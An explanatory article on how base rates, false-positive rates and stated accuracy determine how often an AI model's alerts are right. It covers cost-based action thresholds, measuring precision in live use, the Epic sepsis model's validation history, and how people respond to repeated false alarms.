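# How false positives and stated accuracy affect whether people act on an AI model's alerts

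## What an alert's error rates say, and what accuracy leaves out

An alert system examines cases one at a time and sends a message when one appears to need attention. Hospitals use such systems to check vital signs and catch patients who are getting worse, banks use them to check payments, and security teams use them to check computer logs. Often an AI model gives each case a score, and the system raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. A person then decides how to respond.

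Suppose an analyst at a bank receives an alert on a payment from a model that its supplier describes as "86 percent accurate". She has to decide whether to drop her other work and check the payment. The probability that the payment is fraudulent depends on how common fraud is. For the same model, it can be 86 percent, 41 percent or just under 6 percent, though the stated accuracy is easily mistaken for this probability. Even at 6 percent, she may have good reason to check. The bank, the model and their numbers are illustrative, but the arithmetic applies to any system of this kind.

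### The four outcomes and the rates built from them

Every case that the model judges ends in one of four ways. The model may raise an alert on a real event (a true positive, TP) or on a case where nothing was wrong (a false positive, FP, also called a false alarm). It may stay silent on a harmless case (a true negative, TN) or on a real event (a false negative, FN, also called a miss). The usual performance figures are ratios of these counts:

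- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all cases. This is the share of all cases, alerted or not, that the model classifies correctly.
- Sensitivity, or recall = TP / (TP + FN). This is the share of real events on which the model alerts.
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN). This is the share of harmless cases on which the model alerts. Specificity is 1 minus this rate.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). This is the share of alerts that are right. Medicine calls it positive predictive value.
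- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all cases. This is the share of cases in which the event is really present, which medicine calls prevalence.

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate describe how likely an alert is when the truth about a case is already known. An analyst has the alert but doesn't know the truth, so she needs precision, the probability that an alert is correct. For this reason, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, consider precision more relevant in the clinic than sensitivity or specificity.

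The false-positive rate is easy to mistake for the share of alerts that are false. In the bank example below, the first is 14 percent and the second is 94 percent. People use "false alarm rate" for both, and even specialists sometimes confuse them. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, defines the false alarm rate as the probability of an alarm when there is no intrusion. A page later he calls "a 50% false alarm rate" among 100 alarms intolerable, where the phrase can only mean that half of the alarms are false.

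### One model at three base rates

Let the bank's model have a sensitivity of 86 percent and a specificity of 86 percent. Accuracy is an average of the two, with the base rate as the weight:

accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

The model's sensitivity and specificity are both 86 percent, so its accuracy is 86 percent whatever the base rate. If it screens 10,000 payments, of which 1 percent are fraudulent, it alerts on 86 of the 100 frauds and misses 14. It also alerts on 14 percent of the 9,900 genuine payments, which is 1,386. The analyst therefore receives 1,472 alerts, of which 86 are right, a precision of 5.8 percent.

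| Base rate | True alerts | False alerts | Misses | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of a model that never alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86 | 1,386 | 14 | 5.8% | 86% | 99% |
| 10% | 860 | 1,260 | 140 | 41% | 86% | 90% |
| 50% | 4,300 | 700 | 700 | 86% | 86% | 50% |

The general formula, which is Bayes' theorem, is

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) / (base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

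Whatever the starting odds of fraud, an alert multiplies them by the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which here is 0.86 / 0.14, or about 6. Even odds become about 6 to 1, and odds of 1 to 99 become about 6 to 99.

The last column of the table shows why accuracy is a poor guide when events are rare. At the 1 percent base rate, a program that never raised an alert would catch no fraud but would be 99 percent accurate, 13 points higher than the bank's model. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, gives the same warning about screening for rare conditions. At the same base rate, even a model whose alerts were all wrong could match the bank model's 86 percent accuracy. If it missed all 100 frauds and raised 1,300 false alarms, it would still classify 8,600 of the 10,000 payments correctly.

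A supplier can therefore honestly give 86 percent as the *stated accuracy*, the figure that users hear, while the analyst sees a much lower one. She works through alerts and rarely looks at the 8,514 genuine payments that the model correctly did not flag. Her *observed accuracy*, the performance that she sees for herself, will therefore be close to the precision, with about one alert in seventeen being right.

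The same is true of real tests. For breast cancer screening in women over 40, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives a sensitivity of 80 percent, a specificity of 90 percent and a base rate of 1 percent, so only about 7 percent of women who test positive once have cancer. Romero-Brufau, Huddleston and colleagues (2015), in *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores*, describe an 18-year-old blood donor whose HIV screening test came back positive some twenty years earlier. The test had almost 100 percent sensitivity and 99.5 percent specificity, but only about 2 in 10,000 female college students of her age carried the virus, so her probability of infection after the positive result was about 4 percent.

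When events are rare, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than sensitivity does. If the bank's model caught every fraud with the same false-positive rate, precision at the 1 percent base rate would rise from 5.8 to 6.7 percent. If its false-positive rate were instead halved to 7 percent, precision would reach 11 percent. Even small changes in specificity can change precision a lot when specificity is close to 100 percent. Romero-Brufau and colleagues consider a hospital score with 99 percent sensitivity and assume a base rate of 2 percent, roughly the daily rate at which patients on general wards deteriorate. Two thirds of the alerts are right if specificity is 99 percent, but only one third are if it is 96 percent.

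Axelsson imagined an extreme case in which a small computer installation writes a million log records a day and two intrusions account for about twenty of them, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be right. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, which sounds excellent, only around 2 percent of its alarms are right.

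### When acting on an alert is right

Whether 5.8 percent is enough depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let C be the cost of acting on a false alert, L the loss from ignoring a true one, and P the precision. If the analyst acts, she wastes C with probability 1 − P, so acting costs her (1 − P) × C on average. If she ignores the alert, she loses L with probability P, so ignoring costs P × L. Acting is the cheaper choice when

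P × L > (1 − P) × C, which rearranges to P > C / (C + L)

Suppose checking a genuine payment costs the bank $10 in staff time and irritated customers, and catching a fraud saves it $200 after the cost of the check. Then L = 20C and the limit is 1/21, or 4.8 percent. The flagged payment's 5.8 percent chance of being fraudulent is above that limit, so the analyst should check it even though she will probably find no fraud.

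If the bank checks nothing, the 100 frauds cost it $20,000. If it checks every alert, it spends $13,860 on false alarms and loses $2,800 to the 14 missed frauds, for a total of $16,660. Checking all 10,000 payments would waste $99,000. Following the alerts is therefore the cheapest of the three policies, by a fairly thin margin. An analyst who ignores them because "they are nearly always wrong" costs her employer money, so low precision alone does not justify ignoring alerts. With this model, she would be right to ignore them only if a missed fraud cost less than 16 times as much as a false alarm (L < 16C).

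Pauker and Kassirer worked out this rule for doctors in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates it as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating a sick patient and H is the net harm of treating a healthy one. This is the same expression, with B in place of L and H in place of C. Van Calster and colleagues apply it to a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons often operate more extensively when the estimate reaches 10 percent, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary major operations for each necessary one. The model's developers consulted clinicians in several countries, who put the reasonable limit anywhere from 5 to 40 percent. The data alone can't determine the correct limit, because it depends on a judgement about harms on which competent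 people differ.

The same reasoning gives a measure of a model's worth called *net benefit*, which Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting. It equals the number of true positives minus C/L times the number of false positives. For the bank, that is 86 − 1,386/20, or about 17 per 10,000 payments. The model is therefore worth as much as one that catches 17 frauds and raises no false alarms.

Some care is needed over what goes into C and L.

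C depends on the action. Reviewing the payment costs $10, but freezing the customer's account might cost $100, and with the same $200 at stake the limit for freezing is 33 percent. An alert at 5.8 percent is enough to justify the review but is far below the limit for freezing. For the same reason, Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds, one for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without any test.

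L covers only the loss that acting can prevent. If the bank recovers just half of the money after a check, L drops to 10C, the limit rises to 9.1 percent, and responding to the alert is no longer worthwhile. This matters most for alerts that forecast something, such as a patient's decline. Djulbegovic and colleagues discuss patients who have had a blood clot and may have another. The new clot is both the diagnosis and the harm that treatment should prevent, so the classic formula counts it twice. For such cases they derive a limit on the risk of the outcome, equal to the harm from treatment divided by the fraction of outcomes that treatment prevents. They also let patients weigh harms differently. The limit is twice as high for a patient who minds the side effects of treatment twice as much as the illness than for one who minds them equally.

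The rule also assumes that each alert takes up equally valuable time. That assumption fails when there are more alerts than people have time to handle, because an hour spent on the fortieth false alarm may be taken from work on a real case. The rule describes what people should do, but users depart from it in practice. Axelsson expected that at a precision of 2 percent nobody would bother to react to the alarm. He may well have been right about security officers, but under the rule they should react whenever an intrusion would do more than 49 times as much harm as a wasted investigation.

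### Number needed to evaluate

Percentages this low are hard to grasp, so hospital researchers often use the reciprocal of precision, called the *number needed to evaluate*. This is the number of alerts somebody has to check to find one real event. A precision of 20 percent means five checks per event, and the bank's 5.8 percent means about seventeen. Under the cost rule, people should act on alerts as long as the number needed to evaluate is below 1 + L/C, which is 21 for the bank.

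Romero-Brufau and colleagues use the measure to argue that hospital alerts shouldn't be held to the standard of precision used in diagnosis. A diagnostic precision under 50 percent is generally unacceptable because most positive results would label a healthy person as sick. A hospital alert only prompts a short bedside visit, and at 50 percent precision a nurse makes two visits for each patient in trouble. Researchers do take much lower levels seriously. *Early Warning Scores in Emergency Department Patients Aged 80 Years or Older* compares existing scores at precisions of 5 and 10 percent, or twenty and ten patients per event. One widely used score, NEWS, caught 71.9 percent of the events at 5 percent precision but 41.5 percent at 10 percent.

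Number needed to evaluate measures the work per event found, but not the size of the queue. To measure that, *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study* adds the *alert rate*, the number of alerts per 100 inpatients per day. The bank's model alerts on 14.7 percent of payments, so the analyst gets about fifteen alerts for every 100 payments, of which on average slightly less than one is fraudulent.

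### Acting on alerts and trusting silence

The absence of an alert also gives people information. An analyst who leaves a payment alone because the model raised no alert is using the model just as much as when she checks a payment it flagged. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer uses *compliance* for acting on an alert and *reliance* for taking no action because there is no alert. He had already suggested the distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001).

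Whether to comply with an alert depends on the model's precision, while whether to rely on its silence depends on how often a silent case hides a real event. At the 1 percent base rate, the bank's model is silent on 8,528 payments, of which 14 are frauds, or about 1 in 600. Its silence is therefore right 99.8 percent of the time, even though its alerts are wrong 94 percent of the time. Axelsson found the same for intrusion detection, that silence is nearly always right where events are rare, and called it the base-rate fallacy in reverse. Much of the model's accuracy when silent comes from the base rate, though, since 99 percent of payments are genuine to begin with.

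Applying the cost rule to both alerts and silences shows when the model is useful. With L = 20C, the limit is 4.8 percent. A random payment has a 1 percent chance of being fraudulent, which is below the limit, and an alert raises that chance above it, so the gain comes from compliance. If a missed fraud instead costs 200 times as much as a wasted check, the limit falls to 0.5 percent, and without the model the bank should check every payment. The gain then comes from reliance, because silence lowers the probability to 0.16 percent and spares the analyst 8,528 checks. The alerts are not worth following if L is below about 16C, and the silences are not worth trusting if L is above about 608C. The model changes what a sensible person would do only between those two values, and neither can be worked out from "86 percent accurate" alone.

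### Why an overall discrimination score does not settle the matter

Developers who know the weakness of accuracy often instead report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which some fields call the C-statistic. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen real event higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

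AUROC does not depend on the base rate or on any particular threshold, and Romero-Brufau and colleagues argue that it is therefore the wrong figure for choosing a hospital alert system. They compare two invented scores, Red, with an AUROC of 0.93, and Blue, with 0.88. At a workable threshold, Red catches 85 percent of deteriorating patients with a precision of about 11 percent, and staff have to answer 16 alerts a day for every 100 patients. Blue catches 70 percent with a precision of 30 percent and 6 alerts a day. They prefer Blue because it is more manageable.

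Van Calster and colleagues object to this criticism. They see no grounds for calling the AUROC misleading, because it properly measures how well a model separates events from non-events at any base rate and was never meant to account for the consequences of errors. They list it among the measures that everyone should report, but agree that it is not enough on its own and that no AUROC value makes a model "useful". In their example, dividing every probability from the ovarian cancer model by 100 leaves the AUROC unchanged, but following the model would then mean withholding major surgery from women who almost certainly have cancer.

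Their objection does expose a gap in the case for Blue. At two deteriorations per 100 patients a day, Red finds about 0.3 more of them than Blue but raises ten more alerts, which is over thirty extra false alarms for each extra patient found. Blue is the better choice if a missed deterioration is 20 times as bad as a needless visit, but Red is better if it is 50 times as bad. Precision and alert rate show this tradeoff and the AUROC does not, but someone still has to decide how much worse a missed deterioration is than a needless visit.

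Real models can also rank cases well and still give alerts that are often wrong. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) report on a competition in which eleven teams submitted models to detect early cancer in images of Barrett's oesophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that raises the risk of cancer. The organisers used 100 harmless images for each image with a growth, close to the ratio doctors meet in routine surveillance, and measured precision at the threshold where a model catches 90 percent of the growths. Several models separated the two kinds of image well overall, but most had low precision. At that ratio and sensitivity, a false-positive rate of 5 percent gives a precision of 15 percent, and half of the alerts are right only if the rate falls to 0.9 percent. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) describes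 a similar reporting problem in criminal justice, where the major validation studies of the risk scores that judges consult before trial typically give the AUROC but rarely the precision at the thresholds in use.

Romero-Brufau and colleagues recommend that developers report sensitivity for each threshold a hospital might choose, along with precision, the number needed to evaluate or the expected number of alerts. This is sound advice, but a precision figure holds only for the base rate at which it was measured. In the ovarian study, 49 percent of the women had a malignant tumour. At the 10 percent threshold, the model classed 578 women as high risk, and 414 of them had a malignant tumour, a precision of 72 percent. In a clinic where 5 percent of tumours are malignant, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a precision of about 12 percent.

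## Measuring how often alerts are right in use

Suppose the bank's supplier tests its model on 1,000 payments, half of them fraudulent. Of the model's 500 alerts, 430 are right, a precision of 86 percent. That figure is correct for the test set, but only 1 percent of the bank's payments are fraudulent, so the analyst will see a precision of 5.8 percent.

Developers fill test sets with real events because, at a 1 percent base rate, they would have to label 50,000 payments to get 500 frauds. A set like this can still yield a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, which the base-rate formula turns into an expected precision for the bank. That estimate depends on both rates staying the same in use, and they often don't. *Transforming sepsis management*, an article on AI tools for detecting sepsis, warns that models with impressive accuracy in research can perform inconsistently in hospitals.

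A better test uses past records in their natural proportions. Yuan, Kabir and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms*, on a model that warns doctors when a cancer patient's symptoms are likely to worsen within 30 days of a treatment. They set the threshold so that each symptom would trigger an alarm before about 10 percent of treatments. For nausea, which worsened after 9.2 percent of treatments, 28.5 percent of the alarms were right and the model caught 34.5 percent of the cases. But this was a simulation on records from 2017 to 2019, so no doctor acted on an alarm, and the figures exclude the many patients who filled in no symptom questionnaire.

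In *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot*, Freitas and Gharib (2026) report how often an AI agent was right in a test and in live use. The agent searches a company's security records for attacks that existing alerts have missed. For the test, they took ten complex incidents, removed the alerts for one phase of the attack and had experts judge what the agent recovered. Its precision was 97 percent. In live use, customers graded 80.1 percent of its alerts as right. The two figures are not directly comparable, because every test incident involved serious malicious activity, which left less room for false alarms, and the test used a newer language model (GPT-5.4) than the live system (GPT-4.1).

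### Deciding what counts as a correct alert

A team that wants to measure how often alerts are right in its own use first needs a written definition of a correct alert. For the bank, an alert might be right if the customer confirms the fraud within 60 days. The definition should also cover cases that reviewers can't settle. If 430 of 500 alerts are right, 50 are wrong and 20 remain unclear, precision is between 86 and 90 percent, and the team can report both figures.

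The share of alerts counted as right can depend heavily on how soon the predicted event must follow. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that scores hospital patients every 15 minutes for their risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. At Oregon Health & Science University, using the same threshold throughout, sepsis followed within four hours for 2 percent of the scores above it, within twelve hours for 4 percent, and at some point in the stay for 26 percent. A nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now needs the four-hour or twelve-hour figure, while the whole-stay figure suits a decision to put the patient on a watch list.

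The measurement must also make clear what reviewers are judging. Freitas and Gharib used customers' grades for the agent's own alert and ignored the verdict on the wider incident, because other alerts in the same incident might have been the reason for it.

### Drawing and labelling the sample

The team then takes a random sample of the live model's alerts and has every one labelled. Relying on feedback that users choose to send is cheaper, but users may be more likely to report some alerts than others.

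Microsoft's figure comes from feedback of this kind. Over 120 days, 208 organisations graded 1,088 alerts, 871 as right and 217 as wrong, though tens of thousands of organisations had the system. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that the feedback is sparse and uneven. They found that the ten most active customers contributed 23 percent of the grades, which suggests that a few customers didn't dominate the feedback. But this doesn't show whether customers were as likely to grade a wrong alert as a right one. The true precision would be about 67 percent if they were twice as likely to grade a right alert, and about 89 percent if they were twice as likely to grade a wrong one.

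A similar doubt affects comparisons between two systems. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the security company CrowdStrike built to detect attackers misusing its own products. In a five-month live trial, investigators reviewed 173 of the model's alerts and found 23 right, or 13.3 percent. Of 1,925 alerts from the older hand-written rules, 71 were right, or 3.7 percent. The gap is too large to be chance. The rules' high-priority alerts had also missed 19 of the model's 23 cases. However, investigators reviewed very different shares of each system's alerts, so the comparison is fair only if they didn't favor the more promising alerts from either system.

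Reviewers should judge each case before they see the model's output. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested how a language model's suggestions affect people labelling text, in an experiment with 410 crowdworkers. People who saw the suggestions worked no faster but felt more confident, and their labels shifted towards the model's. Scoring the model against these labels, rather than labels from unassisted people, raised its F1, a combined measure of precision and sensitivity, by as much as 0.56 on some labels. These were subjective tasks. The effect is probably smaller where firm evidence exists, such as a customer's confirmation of a fraud, but it could still determine reviewers' verdicts on many borderline alerts.

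In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project on classifying speakers from text, annotators saw the model's output only after making their first judgement. Rechecking the disagreements was then useful, because the model had sometimes caught examples that people had missed. Hiding the output is harder with alerts, because a reviewer who sees only alerts knows that the model flagged every case. The team measuring the alerts should therefore mix in unflagged cases and remove anything that reveals the model's verdict. The unflagged cases also help to estimate how many cases the model misses.

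### Putting an interval on the result

If reviewers find 43 of 50 alerts right, precision in the sample is 86 percent, but another 50 alerts would give a somewhat different figure. A 95 percent confidence interval shows how far off the figure might be. It comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 percent of repeated samples. For a proportion, a good choice is the Wilson interval. With x right alerts out of n, p = x/n and z = 1.96,

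centre = (x + z²/2) / (n + z²)

half-width = z × √(n × p × (1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

For 43 out of 50, the centre is 44.92 / 53.84 = 0.834 and the half-width is 1.96 × √(6.02 + 0.96) / 53.84 = 0.096, so the interval runs from about 74 to 93 percent. With ten times as many alerts, 430 out of 500, the interval runs from about 83 to 89 percent, which is roughly a third as wide.

The formula in most textbooks, p ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n), is simpler but unreliable for small samples. If all of 20 alerts are right, it gives an interval from 100 to 100 percent, which implies no uncertainty, while Wilson's gives 84 to 100 percent. Anglin (2026) simulated both in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*. For high proportions and samples under 50, the textbook interval often contained the true value less than 90 percent of the time, and in some cases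 60 percent or less. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small AI evaluations. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, which is Bayesian, did best on simulated yes/no data.

Anglin also gives sample sizes, using a method closely related to the Wilson interval. When about 85 percent of alerts are right, estimating that share to within 10 percentage points takes 51 alerts, to within 5 points takes 199, and to within 2.5 points takes 786.

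How narrow the interval needs to be depends on the decision. Suppose the bank labels 500 of its own alerts and finds 29 right, or 5.8 percent. The interval is 4.1 to 8.2 percent, which includes the 4.8 percent at which checking alerts stops being worth the cost. The bank would need roughly 1,600 labelled alerts for the whole interval to lie above that limit. The supplier's 430 out of 500 gives an interval of 83 to 89 percent, but this accounts only for chance in the sampling, not for differences between the test set and the bank's payments.

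These calculations treat each alert as independent. But alerts from one customer tend to be right or wrong together, and repeated alerts on one event nearly always are. Anglin corrects for this with the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(B − 1), where B is the average number of alerts per group and ρ is the share of the variation in correctness that lies between groups. Dividing the number of alerts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If the 500 alerts came from 50 customers with ten each and ρ was 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9 and the effective sample size about 263, which would widen the interval to 81 to 90 percent.

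### Splitting the figure and dating it

An overall precision figure can hide large differences between sites and types of case. Microsoft's agent was right in 81.0 percent of its alerts about what attackers did after breaking in, but in only 72.9 percent of those about the break-in itself, when there is little evidence and an attack can look like an unusual but harmless login. The second figure is based on 118 alerts and has an interval of 64 to 80 percent. The team needs a separate sample for each group it wants to report, so it helps to choose the groups before sampling.

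Yuan and colleagues tested their symptom model at 82 other cancer centres in Ontario. For loss of appetite, its AUROC ranged from 0.32, which is worse than guessing, to 0.77. Small centres produce some extreme values by chance, but for six of the nine symptoms the results varied more than chance would explain. None of the centre characteristics the researchers examined explained this variation, so a centre could hardly have predicted its own result without measuring it.

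The figure also needs a date, a model version and a threshold. Microsoft's 80.1 percent was measured on a system running GPT-4.1. CrowdStrike's team used what investigators learned in the trial to change the model's inputs and weights, so the 13.3 percent figure may no longer apply. A change in the model, its inputs, the threshold or the cases coming in is a reason to repeat the measurement.

### Estimating misses

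A sample of alerts doesn't show how many events the model missed, so the team also has to label many cases that raised no alert. The bank's model raises no alert on 8,528 of 10,000 payments, and 14 of these are frauds. If reviewers checked a random 500 of the 8,528 payments, they would have a more than 40 percent chance of finding no fraud. The Wilson interval for 0 out of 500 reaches up to 0.76 percent, which would mean 65 missed frauds. Since the model caught 86 frauds, the team could then only place its sensitivity between 57 and 100 percent.

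The bank can learn more from the same amount of labeling by sampling more heavily where misses are likely. It could label the 500 highest-scoring payments that raised no alert and a random 500 of the remaining 8,028. Each fraud found in the first group counts once, and each one found in the second counts as about 16. The estimate stays unbiased as long as the team applies these weights, and it will usually be more precise if most missed frauds scored just below the threshold.

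Many teams measure sensitivity against events they already know about, which takes less work but tends to overstate how much the system catches. CrowdStrike's model caught 39 percent of 28 known cases of abuse, with an interval of 24 to 58 percent, while the high-priority rules caught 4 percent. The known cases came from earlier alerts, investigations and attacks staged by the company's own staff. They could not include abuse that nobody had noticed, which may well be the hardest to catch. Drew and colleagues also tuned the model's weights on the same set of records, though this doesn't affect the precision figure from the live trial.

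### The Epic sepsis model, 2021 to 2026

Most of these difficulties appear in the longer history of the sepsis model that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. Epic Systems, which sells software for patient records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7 percent of which involved sepsis. They found an AUROC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic's own figure. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, a later test in two emergency departments, cites earlier findings of 33 percent sensitivity and 12 percent precision for admitted patients at standard thresholds.

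Much of the disagreement with Epic was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a researcher on the 2021 study says Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise and not clinically meaningful.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model that hospitals can tune to their own past patients. It also addressed earlier criticisms, including that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor, when a doctor who orders them often already suspects an infection. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, with thresholds that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases. Precision per visit was 13 to 26 percent for the new version and 7 to 14 percent for the old one. As of August 2025, Epic reported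 that 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the original.

The results for the second version show how much the figure depends on the site and on the way of counting:

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | False-positive rate per visit | Precision per visit | Precision per score, whole stay | Precision per score, next 4 hours |
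|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 26% | 2% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 14% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 24% | 2% |

MetroHealth had the lowest base rate but higher precision per visit than Michigan, because the model raised far fewer false alarms there.

A patient whose score stays high can trigger many alerts, so precision calculated by counting each patient once may not match what staff see. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, ran the second version of the sepsis model silently at three Boston-area hospitals, without tuning it to the hospitals' patients. Precision was 14.5 percent per hospitalisation, or about six false alarms for each true one. Judged hour by hour, it was about 4 percent, or 24 false alarms for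 each true one.

Tuttle and colleagues attribute the gap to how each figure is calculated. The first uses only the highest score from each hospitalisation. For patients who developed sepsis, that score comes from the eight hours before it began, so any earlier alerts are left out. The second uses a new prediction for each patient every hour, and an alert counts as false unless sepsis follows within eight hours. In the table, when any sepsis later in the stay counts, only Emory has a much lower precision per score than per visit. With a four-hour limit, precision per score falls to between 2 and 4 percent at all four health systems. Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by muting repeats for some hours, but Wong, Currey and colleagues found that precision still stayed low.

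Once alerts are live, they can also influence the labels. The definition of sepsis in the 2026 study depends partly on whether doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to do so. A false alarm could then be counted as correct. Wong and colleagues report that sepsis rates did not change after the new version went live. This is only partly reassuring, because the old version had already been sending alerts at the same hospitals, so the earlier rates could have been inflated too. Running the model silently, as in Boston, avoids the problem. The four health systems could not run both versions silently because they depended on the alerts to care for patients.

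## Choosing the alert threshold, given how people respond to false alarms

The bank can change how many false alarms its analyst sees by moving the threshold, without retraining the model. Lowering the threshold catches more frauds but also produces more false alarms. Suppose the bank buys a stronger model and tries two thresholds, A and B, on the same 10,000 payments, 100 of them fraudulent. The numbers are again illustrative.

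| | Threshold A (lower) | Threshold B (higher) | Extra alerts at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 95 | 75 | 20 |
| False alerts | 1,386 | 99 | 1,287 |
| Misses | 5 | 25 | |
| Precision | 6.4% | 43% | 1.5% |
| Accuracy | 86% | 99% | |

At threshold A, the new model is once again "86 percent accurate". If a missed fraud still costs 20 times as much as a wasted check, the average precision of A's alerts is above the bank's 4.8 percent limit, but most of the alerts belong to a group whose precision is well below it. Every payment that scores above B also scores above A, so A's alerts include all 174 of B's, which contain 75 of the frauds. The other 1,307 alerts contain only 20 frauds, a precision of 1.5 percent, and checking them costs more than it saves. Moving from B to A saves money only if a missed fraud costs more than 64 times as much as a wasted check (1,287 wasted checks / 20 frauds).

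Alert thresholds tend to be low. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (Wiczorek and Meyer, 2019) attributes this to a fail-safe approach, in which designers try above all to avoid misses and accept that most alarms will be false.

The calculation above assumes that the analyst responds to alerts the same way at both settings. At B, almost half the alerts are frauds, while at A she gets about fifteen false alarms for each fraud. If she starts skipping alerts at A, she may miss more frauds than the 20 extra ones that the lower threshold flags.

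### Response rates after repeated false alarms

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied this problem in the 1970s and described it in *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* (1984). He warned volunteers of an electric shock, cancelled it, and later warned them of another. The second warning frightened them less. But these experiments measured fear, and a person can act on an alarm without being afraid.

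A later study, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995), directly measured how people responded to alarms that were right 25, 50 or 75 percent of the time. About 90 percent of participants responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called *probability matching*. The other 10 percent responded to all alarms or none.

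Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If both errors are equally bad and 75 percent of alarms are true, a person who answers every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. A person who answers a random three quarters of them is right only 62.5 percent of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). The loss is much larger when precision is low and misses do a lot of harm. At threshold A, a matching analyst would check 95 of the 1,481 alerts and find about 6 frauds. At B, she would check 75 alerts and find about 32. The estimate for A assumes the finding holds at a precision well below the 25 percent that Bliss and colleagues tested, so it shows the direction of the effect better than its size.

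*System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) measured response times and found that speed rose with precision in something closer to a step than a steady increase. People mostly responded quickly when at least 39 percent of warnings were right, but clearly slowed down at 25 percent. If people respond in steps, a threshold change that raises precision from 6 to 20 percent might achieve nothing, while one that raises it from 25 to 40 percent might achieve a lot. If they instead respond in proportion to precision, every gain in precision brings more responses.

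*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments, with 256 participants in total, that covered a wider range of alarm precision. Participants did a quality-control task with the help of an alarm while working on one or two other tasks. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were right. In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check an alarm. At a precision of 50 percent or less, most students settled on one of two strategies, both of which left many alarms unanswered.

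Some of this is sensible, because when both errors are equally bad, people should ignore alarms that are right only 10 or 30 percent of the time. The result is also hard to apply to thresholds, because Manzey and colleagues varied precision by changing the base rate, so their low-precision groups also saw few real events. Moving the bank's threshold changes precision without changing how common fraud is.

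### Whether false alarms also reduce reliance

The studies so far concern compliance, or acting on alerts. Meyer argued that false alarms should affect compliance, while misses should affect reliance, or taking no action when there is no alert. On this account, a lower threshold partly makes up for its false alarms by missing fewer frauds. At A, only 1 in about 1,700 unflagged payments is fraudulent, compared with 1 in about 390 at B. The analyst might act on fewer alerts at A but would have more reason to leave unflagged payments alone.

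Simulated drone flights gave Meyer's account some support. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had four groups of participants fly missions while searching the ground for targets and watching the aircraft's gauges. One group had no aid for the gauges and another had a perfect one. The other two had aids that were 60 percent reliable, one with a low threshold that produced false alerts and the other with a high threshold that produced misses. Where the pilots looked was consistent with Meyer's account. In related drone experiments, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, and misses with poorer performance on the pilots' other tasks. The second result makes sense because a pilot whose aid misses failures has to keep looking at the gauges, which leaves less attention for the search.

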